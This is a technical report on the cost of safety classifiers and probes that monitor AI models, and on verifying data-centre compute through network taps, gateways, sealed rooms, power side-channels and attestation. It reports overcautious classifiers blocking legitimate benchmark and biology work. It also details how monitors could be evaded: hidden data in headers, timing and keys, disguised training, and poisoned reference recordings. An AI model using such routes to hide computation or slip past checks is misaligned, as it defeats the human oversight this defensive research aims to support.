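A provider can save most of this compute by running a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on what the first one flags. If *c1* and *c2* are the costs of the two stages per request, and *r* is the share of requests that go on to the second, the average cost is

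**cost = *c1* + *r* × *c2***

If the second stage is the 3.6% classifier above, the first stage uses a third as much compute, and 10% of traffic goes on to the second, the overhead is 1.2% + 0.1 × 3.6% = 1.56%. This is less than half the 3.6% overhead of running the second classifier on all traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system with these proportions. Its first stage was about a third the size of the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the total compute, as the formula predicts (1.2/1.56). When *r* is this small, improving the second stage adds little compute, and any large saving has to come from the first stage.

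The second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so it cannot catch anything the first stage misses. Developers therefore set a low threshold for flagging in the first stage. Many false alarms are acceptable because each one leads to a closer check rather than a refusal.

### Why probes are nearly free

A language model's internal values, called activations, contain much of the information the model has extracted from the text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the text seems. The probe doesn't need to process the text again because it uses activations the monitored model has already computed.

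Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate the saving for a model with 27 billion parameters, which they take to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation:

**2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token**

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, 21,000 times as many as the probe. The probe adds about 0.0007% to the monitored model's computation.

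Probes are surprisingly accurate for their size. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared them with classifiers of several sizes on prompts about biological weapons. The better probes did better than a classifier using 2% of the monitored model's compute but worse than one using 9%. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer worked about as well as a separate classifier using 25%, with an estimated overhead of roughly 4%. But nobody had tried to attack these detectors, and a probe may hold up less well under direct attack because it is part of the model that the attacker is manipulating.

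A probe works only on the model it was trained on, so each new model needs its own. Only someone with access to the model's internals can run a probe.

### The 2026 version of Constitutional Classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues combined both ideas. In their final system, a probe reads all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The verdict then combines both scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. This improves detection because the two tend to make different mistakes.

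The four designs compared all covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Paid testers tried to break each one. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five prohibited questions.

| Design | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
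| One classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Ordinary engineering accounts for much of the drop from 150% to 27.8%. A newer classifier with faster software cut the compute required by a factor of three before the first stage was added. The further drop to 3.5% matches the formula's prediction for a first stage that uses almost no compute. The two-classifier design uses 0.43 times as much compute as its second stage alone, and the probe design uses about 0.055 times as much, an eightfold reduction.

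The table's percentages are relative to a rebuilt version of the older design, not to the monitored model. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at about 1% of the model's compute. That is plausible, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead would be 0.8%.

The evidence on refusals and robustness is weaker than the evidence on compute. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but its rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the new architecture. The final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Some refusals may also have been correct, because the rate counts all flagged traffic.

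Testers found only one vulnerability in the final system, too few to rank its robustness against the other designs. If it were as vulnerable as the two-classifier design, they would have found one or none in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. At the previous generation's rate, the chance would be about 12%. But the results suggest that the 40-fold saving didn't make the system much easier to break.

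### Other production systems

OpenAI has disclosed a much higher figure. In some launches up to October 2025, it devoted as much as 16% of total compute to safety reasoning. If the total includes the safety reasoning, the overhead ratio is 16/84, or 19%. OpenAI uses small classifiers to find content in sensitive areas such as biology and self-harm, and a reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then judges that content against a policy. OpenAI often starts with strict policies and heavy checking when it releases a model, then adjusts them as it learns about the risks, so 16% is closer to a peak than to a typical level. It also runs some checks in parallel with the service, which avoids making users wait but doesn't reduce the compute needed.

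A larger safety model doesn't always perform better. On ToxicChat, a test based on real user queries, OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports F1 scores of 79.9% for the 20-billion-parameter version, 79.3% for the 120-billion-parameter version and 81.3% for Safety Reasoner. F1 combines the share of flags that were right with the share of violations found. OpenAI notes that ordinary classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can beat its reasoning models.

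Google uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in its Gemini models. This is a harder task than spotting weapons questions, because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the classifier. They compared their preferred probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

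| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short harmful prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Harmful multi-turn conversations missed | 26% | 14% |

A simple probe that averages its score over the whole text missed 99% of the harmful requests in very long prompts, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average. The preferred probe averages the score over short windows of text and uses the highest average.

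When the probe's result was inconclusive, Kramár and colleagues used Flash's classification instead. With Flash handling about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. They estimated that such a combination costs roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The two-stage formula gives about a twelfth when 8% of prompts go to Flash, so the lower estimate probably reflects a setting that sends Flash fewer prompts, or prompts that are shorter than average.

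### The cost of false alarms

Mistaken refusals are now a bigger drawback of a good classifier than the compute it uses. At a million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals a day. If ten of the refused requests were dangerous, the other 490, or 98%, would be mistakes.

Refusals become much more common when the prohibited area is broad. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. Flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in just under 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had deliberately made the classifiers too strict so that it could release the model sooner.

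False alarms also affect some uses much more than others, which an average hides. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because its classifiers kept diverting their prompts, including 100% of those on the ProgramBench benchmark. The model also launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that two months later, a retrained classifier cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. The improvement came from rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, which took expert time and new training data but need not add any compute per request.

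Customers can pay some of the cost directly. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for requests that its biology classifier blocked before the model answered, but not for those its cybersecurity classifier blocked at the same point. It explained that the categories it charges for have the lowest rates of false alarms.

### Classifiers and encrypted data

A classifier has to read plain text, so it has to run where the provider decrypts the data, not on a network tap that captures only encrypted traffic. In an ordinary service this is easy, because the provider already decrypts every prompt for the model. If a customer allows decryption only inside a trusted execution environment, the classifier has to run there too.

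Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their traffic for 30 days. Some companies objected. The Stack reports that a system Anthropic introduced with Fable 5.1 lets customers store this data in their own cloud accounts, though Anthropic's software still monitors it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* adds that customers can hold the encryption keys and that the option doesn't change API prices. The monitoring software still needs access to the decrypted text.

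An outside verifier must also check that the classifier ran at all, and with the agreed rules and threshold. Even paying customers may not know which checks apply to them. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard, invisible to users, against using the model to develop frontier language models. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. A trusted execution environment can attest that the classifier ran. Alternatively, the provider can commit to the classifier's verdict on every request, so that the verifier can rerun the classifier on a sample and compare the results.

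In these examples, a probe takes less compute to run than a separate classifier but more to verify. The verifier can replay a separate classifier with only the text and the classifier's weights. Replaying the 3.6% classifier on 1% of requests adds about 0.04% to the monitored model's compute. Replaying a probe requires the monitored model's weights, because the verifier has to run that model to recreate the activations. This adds 0.5% in the earlier example.

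## Checking encrypted data-centre traffic

Running a classifier or replaying a request requires readable text. But much of the traffic entering and leaving a data centre is encrypted, and neither customers nor rival states want a verifier to read all of it. A network tap (a device on the cables that copies or fingerprints traffic) can still help, because the verifier can store a fingerprint of the encrypted data and later ask what the data contained. Other checks measure things that encryption doesn't hide, such as how much data leaves a server or how much power a chip draws.

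### Where a request is readable

A prompt leaves the user's computer encrypted with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. Cankaya and colleagues describe its path through a typical data centre. The prompt is still encrypted when it reaches the outer router, since large operators also encrypt traffic between their own sites. A frontend gateway inside the building decrypts it and sends it over the internal network to a server. Many operators leave this internal traffic unencrypted, but some encrypt it again so that only the server can read the prompt. The server then spreads the model's work over several GPUs, which send each other intermediate values rather than text. The answer returns by the same route.

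| Position of the tap | State of the data | What a tap can capture |
|---|---|---|
| At the outer router | Encrypted | Amounts, timing and addresses |
| Behind the frontend gateway | Often readable | Prompts and answers, mixed with file transfers, remote logins and other customers' traffic |
| Behind the frontend gateway, with internal encryption | Encrypted | Amounts, timing and packet headers |
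| Between GPUs | Numbers, which may be encrypted | The model's intermediate values, which mean little without the matching text |

The main proposals let a tap behind the gateway send out only hashes, because copying everything to the verifier would expose customers' conversations and the provider's trade secrets.

### What a hash of ciphertext proves

A tap can hash ciphertext it cannot read, and the hash commits the provider to that exact traffic. The provider later hands over the ciphertext and the key, and the verifier checks the ciphertext against the hash and decrypts it. The provider should also commit to the key, because with some common ciphers a sender can prepare one ciphertext that decrypts to two different texts under two keys.

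Until then, the verifier learns almost nothing. In the 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya points out that the hashes hide even the type of content. The tap cuts the data stream at arbitrary points, so one hash may cover the end of an answer and the start of a file download. The provider can add a manifest that labels the hashes, for example by listing which range covers the answer to which request. The verifier doesn't have to trust these labels, because an audit will show whether they were right.

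A hash of readable text can reveal the text if it is short enough to guess. Many services send answers to the user one token at a time. If the tap hashes each of these messages separately and the rest of the message is predictable, the verifier can hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much text a hash must cover to prevent this. A specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes per second can compute about 5.2 × 10^20 in a month, enough to try every sequence of three tokens and about a third of all sequences of four. Real text is easier to guess. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, the same chip can try every sequence of six and about half of those of seven. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens per message, or hashing many messages together. Hashing ciphertext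 avoids the problem, since the verifier would also have to guess the key.

### The gateway design

The 2026 design by Cankaya and colleagues places a "Secure Gateway Device" between the frontend gateway and the internal network, where traffic is usually readable. Everything that enters or leaves the servers must pass through the device, which is meant to stop the provider from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work.

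Hashing the content isn't enough for this, because a message also carries information in its packaging. Every network packet has a header with fields that the sender can fill more or less freely, such as a port number, and a provider could use them to signal to someone outside. The timing of packets can carry a signal too. The device removes both before the traffic goes on:

1. It replaces the free header fields with random numbers, and keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right place.
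2. It holds packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule.
3. It hashes the content and sends the hash to the verifier over a separate optical fibre.
4. A splitter on this fibre gives the provider a copy of the hash, which the provider compares with one computed from its own records.

A party that chose the random numbers in step 1 alone could hide a message in them, so both sides choose them together. Each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them bit by bit, writing 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ. If the provider picks 0110 and the verifier picks 1010, the result is 1100. The result is random as long as at least one side picked at random. The parties prepare these numbers in bulk, so no packet has to wait for them.

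The splitters matter because the two sides may be rival states, and neither would trust a chip the other had made or could have tampered with. Cankaya notes in the working paper that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A passive optical splitter contains no electronics. The simplest type is two fibres with their glass cores fused so that part of the light goes each way, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. In the gateway, each party uses its own processors and checks the other's through split copies of the same light. The verifier can trust its own hash processor, and the provider can see that this processor sends out only correct hashes.

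The device controls only the cables it sits on, so inspectors would have to make sure that data can't leave through a radio transmitter, hidden cable or power line. The device also doesn't detect undeclared computation directly, and a provider could still run such work if it needed to send out only a tiny result.

#### Delay, storage and price

Re-timing is the main source of delay. The paper's calculations assume a buffer of 10 milliseconds, though the paper allows for up to 100 in one place. A chat user would hardly notice the delay, because generating a token takes around 30 milliseconds and the buffer delays the whole stream once, without adding more delay for each token.

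Hashing requires little hardware. The paper considers a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second, and assumes that every token travels in its own message with about 200 bytes of formatting. The traffic then totals 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits, per second. Twelve hashing circuits can handle 410 gigabits per second and would take up about 13% of a reprogrammable chip that sells for around $4,000. The hashing does not run on the GPUs, so it adds practically nothing to the overhead ratio.

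Storage is more substantial. Over a year, the verifier would collect 200 petabytes of hashes and the provider would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the provider's storage would cost about €22.5 million, using 28-terabyte hard drives at €500 each, which they put at less than 1% of the data centre's cost. That seems right for the drives alone, which would cost 0.9% as much as the GPUs if those cost €2.5 billion, assuming €25,000 each. The verifier's drives would add €3.6 million. The estimate leaves out spare copies, servers and electricity.

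These figures are deliberately pessimistic. Storing only the tokens, at about 4 bytes each, would shrink the answers to 25 petabytes. Prompts, which the paper treats as negligible, would then need about 225 petabytes, because they are nine times as long as the answers in the average OpenRouter request. The total of 250 petabytes is still a fifth of the original estimate.

Nobody has built the device yet, but its parts exist in other industries. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 commercial devices to tap and timestamp its network traffic, and other researchers have built header-cleaning equipment that keeps up with links of 100 gigabits per second. But the authors' own simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, some 2,600 times slower than one such link. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The design would then need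 testing by people who try to defeat it.

### Stored keys and sealed facilities

If a data centre also encrypts its internal links, the gateway can't read the traffic in the position described above. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the gateway hash the ciphertext and still clean the headers, which remain readable. The provider stores the session key (the temporary key for one connection) with its own record of the text. If the verifier later picks that traffic for a check, the provider supplies the key and a separate verification facility decrypts the traffic. By then the session has ended, so the key no longer protects any new traffic.

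The keys need little storage space. One 32-byte key for each of OpenRouter's roughly 330 million daily requests would take up about 11 gigabytes a day. Keeping the keys safe is harder. Internet protocols discard session keys so that a later break-in can't expose old conversations, and archiving them removes this protection for as long as the agreement requires them to be kept.

The verifier doesn't get to read the decrypted text either. In Cankaya's working paper, the check happens in a sealed room inside the provider's own data centre, so confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The room could be as small as three server racks and contains at least three separate computers: one that the provider trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. A check works as follows:

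1. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants to check, over a link that carries data in only one direction.
2. The provider supplies the matching traffic, its manifest entries and whatever is needed for an exact replay, such as the batch size.
3. Each computer reassembles the messages, compares them with the hashes and re-runs the inference.
4. Each computer tests whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
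5. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a minimal result leaves the room, which may be no more than a list of the hashes that passed.

Re-running a large model takes fast GPUs, which are too complex for either side to vouch for. Cankaya suggests that each side's small, trusted computer give its GPUs only the input and withhold the provider's claimed output. Without access to that output, a GPU can only match it by doing the computation.

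If the provider can't produce the traffic for a hash, it fails the check. If the replay gives a different output, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the parties have to investigate. A dishonest computer could also deliberately cause a disagreement between the computers. Because a disagreement blocks the result, each such "fault" can leak one bit to the outside, so the parties would have to agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate.

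The sealed room needs much stricter protection than the rest of the site because the verifier's machines there handle model weights and customer data, and leaking even a few bits could be damaging. A slow leak from the servers to the provider's accomplices may not matter much. The replay takes no more computation than the replays described earlier, except that it is repeated on each side's hardware. With three sets of machines, an exact replay of 1% of requests would add 3% to the compute instead of 1%. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, but gives no full estimate.

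A government requirement to store keys would also raise a legal question. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines such rules under the US Constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. It finds serious concerns where monitoring needs access to encrypted user data or forces companies to build a way to decrypt it. A sealed room reduces what the government sees, but the provider would still have to build and keep a way to decrypt the data.

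### Who chooses the keys

Encryption keys can also hide information, because they have to be unpredictable. A provider that picks its own keys could use secret data instead of random numbers, and whoever is at the other end of the connection would receive that data with the key. A fresh 32-byte key for every OpenRouter request could carry up to 11 gigabytes of hidden data a day. Replay with a tolerance may leave 0.1 bit per token available for hidden data, which would come to 25 gigabytes a day for the same traffic.

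A fixed rule for generating keys would remove the provider's freedom to choose them, but anyone who knew the rule could then predict the keys. Cankaya and colleagues suggest, though only in a footnote, that the provider and verifier could generate the keys jointly, in the same way as the random header fields. Both sides see the result of a joint coin flip, so the verifier would know the session keys. The gateway sends the verifier only hashes, which the keys can't decrypt. But if the verifier is a state whose intelligence service can copy the ciphertext elsewhere on its route, it could read everything. The parties would need a way to prove that a key came from the coin flip without revealing the key to the verifier.

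### Measuring what remains unexplained

The abstract of *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal presented at the ICML 2026 conference, describes a system designed for encrypted traffic. All traffic to and from the provider's isolated servers passes through a device called an interlock, which commits to it in encrypted form. The verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the provider must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less unexplained information the output can contain.

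Information theory provides a natural measure of this room. An outcome predicted with probability *p* carries −log2(*p*) bits of new information. Suppose a recomputation gives 98% of the tokens in an answer a probability of 99% each, and the remaining 2% a probability of 1 in 1,000. A well-predicted token then leaves 0.014 bits unexplained and a surprising one about 10, so the average is

**0.98 × 0.014 + 0.02 × 10 ≈ 0.21 bits per token**

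More than 90% of the bound comes from the few surprising tokens. The provider can therefore lower it most by removing the causes of rare mismatches, for example with deterministic kernels.

This measure gives the verifier a limit on hidden information even if the replay is imperfect, whereas an exact replay either matches or fails. An agreement could set the limit according to what it has to prevent, since moving a terabyte of model weights takes much more hidden capacity than leaking a password.

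The proposal includes three ways to recompute confidentially. The provider can do it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can do it inside one that the provider controls, or the provider can supply a zero-knowledge proof. Recomputing in an enclosure should take about as much compute as other forms of replay, and far less than a proof.

Even when the commitment is to ciphertext, a computation can predict the ciphertext only if the key is one of its inputs, because encrypted text looks random to anyone without the key. If the provider chose the key freely, up to 256 bits per session remain unexplained. The proposal includes a plan for a prototype but no results yet.

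### Traffic between chips

A verifier could also tap the links between GPUs. This would give a much more direct view of the computation and could reveal undeclared training even if no results left the building. Baker and colleagues include such taps in their six layers of verification, but list the analysis as an open problem. Nobody has yet shown how to use all the data that a cluster's chips exchange to confirm that the cluster ran only the declared workload. Baker and colleagues add that the strongest versions of these taps would require redesigned hardware next to the chips.

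Encrypted links would make this harder still. Another of their layers relies on Confidential Computing, a chip security feature that keeps data encrypted outside protected areas. If this covers the links between chips, a tap would capture only ciphertext, so the feature that strengthens one layer would prevent another from reading the traffic. The chips would have to release their session keys to the sealed room, although the feature is largely meant to protect such keys from the data centre's operator.

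The amount of data is a problem even without encryption. Cankaya notes that links between GPUs carry far more data than the outside connection and tolerate much less delay, so a device that re-times packets would slow the model down. He would draw the monitored boundary around a self-contained group of a few hundred chips. For inference, the heavy traffic then stays inside the group, and mainly text, file transfers and control messages cross the boundary. In training, chips may have to exchange data across the whole cluster. The boundary would then have to surround the whole cluster, or the verifier would need to sample the fast links with optical splitters. Engineers have not yet shown that this sampling works at those speeds.

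### Customers whose data nobody may keep

All these schemes require the provider to keep its traffic until the verifier can no longer challenge it, but some customers pay for their data not to be retained. Under xAI's terms for zero data retention, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms of service, customers' content exists in xAI's systems "only transiently", while they produce and return the answer. After that, the verifier still has a hash, but nobody at the provider can produce the data that was hashed.

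In Cankaya's system, missing data counts as a failed check, so an honest provider would fail whenever the sample included a zero-retention customer. If the agreement exempts this traffic instead, a dishonest provider can label undeclared work as zero-retention. If much of the traffic is exempt, the detection probabilities calculated earlier apply only to the rest.

A few arrangements could narrow the gap:

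- The verifier could draw its sample within seconds of each answer, so that the sealed room can replay the request before the provider deletes it. This needs enough spare hardware to keep up, and customers' contracts would have to allow the check.
- Customers could keep the records and the keys themselves and supply them on request. Anthropic's arrangement for storing safety logs in customers' own cloud accounts is a step in this direction. A customer who was helping the provider cheat could refuse or claim to have lost the data.
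- The verifier could buy the service under the same terms and keep its own prompts and answers. This tests whether the provider runs the declared model for zero-retention customers, but reveals nothing about what other customers or the provider itself are doing.

Verification can also use metadata when transcripts aren't available. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026, pacing-ai.com) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing between research, customers and other uses. Companies would log every workload, and an independent auditor would check the result. For inference, the log would record who made the request, the type of GPU, the time, the GPU-hours, the model, the tokens, and whether the data feeds into training. It would include the transcript unless the traffic is zero-retention. Zero-retention work for a customer would still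 count as serving customers, based on its metadata.

This is enough for an auditor to add up GPU-hours and check the numbers for consistency. If a model normally generates 7 million tokens per GPU-hour and the zero-retention entries show only 3 million, the company has to explain what the rest of the computing was used for. A tap helps even if it can't decrypt anything, because the amount of ciphertext roughly indicates the amount of text.

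However, the auditor can't tell from the metadata what the work was for, and the proposal also allows zero-retention entries for the company's own internal inference. In the proposal's sample disclosure, 19% of computing serves customers. If a third of that were zero-retention, the auditor couldn't inspect the content behind about 6% of all computing, which is as large as the total error Dean and Larsen hope to achieve with stronger auditing.

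### Limits on bandwidth

A verifier who can't read the traffic can still limit its volume. Large training runs usually exchange huge amounts of data between servers, while inference mostly sends text. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference workloads naturally divide into separate compartments and that frontier training can't, so a verifier could rule out such training without seeing confidential data.

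Companies already use bandwidth limits for security. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic has adopted upload limits so that stealing a model's weights would take a long time. They say the weak point is the text that inference servers generate, now around a terabyte a day, because a company can't restrict this output without restricting its own service.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a blog post, proposes much tighter limits for an international agreement. Inspectors could replace the fast cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second, with ones that carry 100 megabytes per second. They could also use simple taps to confirm that each rack, equivalent to about 100 H100 GPUs, sends and receives no more than 100 kilobytes per second. At that rate, copying even a small 3-gigabyte model into a rack would take more than eight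 hours.

The limit of 100 kilobytes comes from an estimate of Google's traffic. In late 2025, Google had the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s, or 30,000 such racks, and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. That is about 6,200 tokens per rack per second. The post gives 12 billion, which must be a slip, but its figure of 20 kilobytes per second is about right, at three to four bytes per token.

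An average over all of Google's chips understates the output of a busy rack, though, because many of those chips were idle or doing other work. At the 2,000 tokens per GPU per second that Cankaya and colleagues assume, 100 GPUs generate 200,000 tokens per second. Without formatting, this text amounts to about 800 kilobytes per second, eight times the limit of 100 kilobytes per second. With 200 bytes of formatting per token, it amounts to 40 megabytes per second. The limit could therefore reduce a fully loaded rack's output to an eighth or less, unless providers compressed the text.

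The post also doubts that bandwidth limits alone would slow training much. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into generating answers, which is inference and needs little communication. The author thinks that any one of three additional measures would probably be enough against current training methods:

- accounting for more than 95% of the servers' computing or memory,
- replay accurate enough to leave less than 0.01% of the output unexplained,
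- erasing the servers' memory every few minutes.

A verifier can erase servers' memory without decrypting anything by having the servers fill it with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of that data. A server that had kept something else in that space could not answer in time. But according to Cankaya, filling the working memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes and filling their solid-state drives takes hours, so wiping everything every few minutes is not yet practical. The post's author first called the feasibility of all three measures an open question, then added that replay and checks on memory use are probably workable.

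### Measuring a data centre's power

A power meter can measure the electricity that computation uses whether or not the data is encrypted, because it doesn't read the data. Metering also adds no work for the GPUs.

During training, chips switch about once a second between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a single meter for a whole facility can detect this pattern. In simulations, two readings per second were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the compute needed to train a model by 93–267%. All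 the power data was simulated, so the method still needs to be tested in a real data centre.

Total power is much less informative about the amount of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit on the operations a provider could hide:

**hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in other energy use) / (lowest energy per hidden operation)**

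Suppose a provider declares 100 operations that each use between 1.0 and 1.5 joules, so their total energy is uncertain by 50 joules. If cooling and idle power add another 10 joules of uncertainty, and a hidden operation can use as little as 0.8 joules, the provider can hide at most (50 + 10)/0.8 = 75 operations. The uncertainty is large in practice because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values and the chip's voltage, all of which the provider controls.

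On A100 GPUs, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 116% of the machine's capacity. It can exceed 100% because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and hidden work could use a format that runs twice as fast. This limit assumes that every condition favours the provider at once, but the paper also found a specific schedule that would hide at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions, which include letting the verifier re-run the declared work. A tight limit from power data therefore depends on access to readable records, in a sealed room or elsewhere.

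### The current drawn by one GPU

A sensor on a single GPU's power cable picks up far more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) trained a classifier on recordings from such sensors. It distinguished training from inference and other work with 97% accuracy on model families it hadn't seen, but accuracy fell to 48–88% on one kind of disguised training its examples lacked, until they added another test.

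The method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) does not need such examples. The verifier records the current while the GPU does only its declared work, and a monitor trained on these recordings then flags anything different. Kimpson tested this on an H200 with a sensor clamped around its supply cable, using 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was inference and idling, and the prohibited work was training, either undisguised or disguised in one of five ways.

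The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a continuous test, it raised an alarm when it flagged three out of five consecutive windows. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, the shortest of which lasted about five seconds. The median detection delay was 3.0 seconds.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the result is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur on a busy server. The monitor raised none during that half hour, which is still statistically compatible with a rate as high as six per hour. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours on each GPU would mean over 11,000 an hour in a data centre with 100,000 GPUs. A large training run occupies many GPUs for weeks, so a verifier could ignore isolated alarms and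 investigate only those that persist across many chips. Kimpson tested a single GPU and a model with only 168 million parameters, and the disguises weren't tuned to defeat this monitor.

The method depends on the quality of the reference recording, which has two parts. The monitor learns what declared work looks like from the first part, and the second sets the alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idling out of both parts, the monitor was in alarm during 99.97% of idle time, which is an obvious failure. When idling was missing from only the first part, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to work perfectly.

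A dishonest provider could cause the same silent failure by training while the verifier makes the recording. Adding about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes used to set the threshold made the monitor miss the best-disguised case. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording, spread it over several days and later run known training on the GPU to check that the monitor flags it. This test training has to be well disguised, because the monitor that missed the best-disguised case still flagged over 99% of undisguised training.

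An alarm shows only that the GPU did something unlike the declared work. The monitor reacted just as strongly to ordinary scientific computing as to training, and a customer's unusual but legitimate request might have the same effect. To find the cause, the verifier would have to open the records for that period, which is possible only if the provider kept both the traffic and its keys.

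## Computing on data that stays encrypted

Providers normally decrypt every prompt, but hospitals, banks and other customers with confidential data may want to hide theirs from the provider. A trusted execution environment decrypts the prompt inside a protected part of the hardware that the operator can't read. In multi-party computation, several servers each hold a share of the data that means nothing by itself. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it.

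Trusted execution environments also produce a signed statement of what they ran. Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption hide the prompt but don't show what the servers did with it, so customers who use them need a separate way to check the computation.

### Protected hardware and attestation

In a server with Nvidia GPUs, the protected environment covers both the main processor and the GPU. The processor runs a confidential virtual machine and encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the server's operating system never holds. Intel calls this technology TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. The GPU runs in a confidential mode that blocks the rest of the server from accessing its memory. As Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the hardware also encrypts data passing between the processor and the GPU,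 and between GPUs.

Attestation lets someone far away check this arrangement before sending any data:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads.
2. The processor signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings, including whether confidential mode is on.
4. The customer or verifier checks both signatures and compares the reported values with those of approved hardware and software.
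5. If everything matches, the GPU releases its session keys, and the customer can send a prompt that only the virtual machine can decrypt.

The verifier learns that approved software started on genuine hardware. To identify the model that ran, the verifier needs that software to hash the weights as it loads them and add the hash to the signed statement. The guarantee then covers every request the machine handles, whereas replay covers only a sample. But attestation doesn't show that the approved software works correctly. The attestation would still be valid if the approved version contained a fault like Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug. It also doesn't cover chips outside the environment, on which a provider could run undeclared work.

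EQTY Lab, a company that works with Nvidia and Intel, sells software that extends attestation. Its certificates record which data and code went into each step of an AI workflow, where the step ran and who ran it. Speaking for the company in the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison (2025) put the compute overhead at 10% but did not explain how the company measured it.

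### Measured slowdowns

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that confidential mode reduced throughput by 4–8% on Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100, with smaller losses for larger batches and inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), a study for Mozilla, reported larger losses on a single H100. Asad and Grunseid tested the newer Blackwell-generation B200. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, but their method was careful because they ran each test with and without protection on the same machine.

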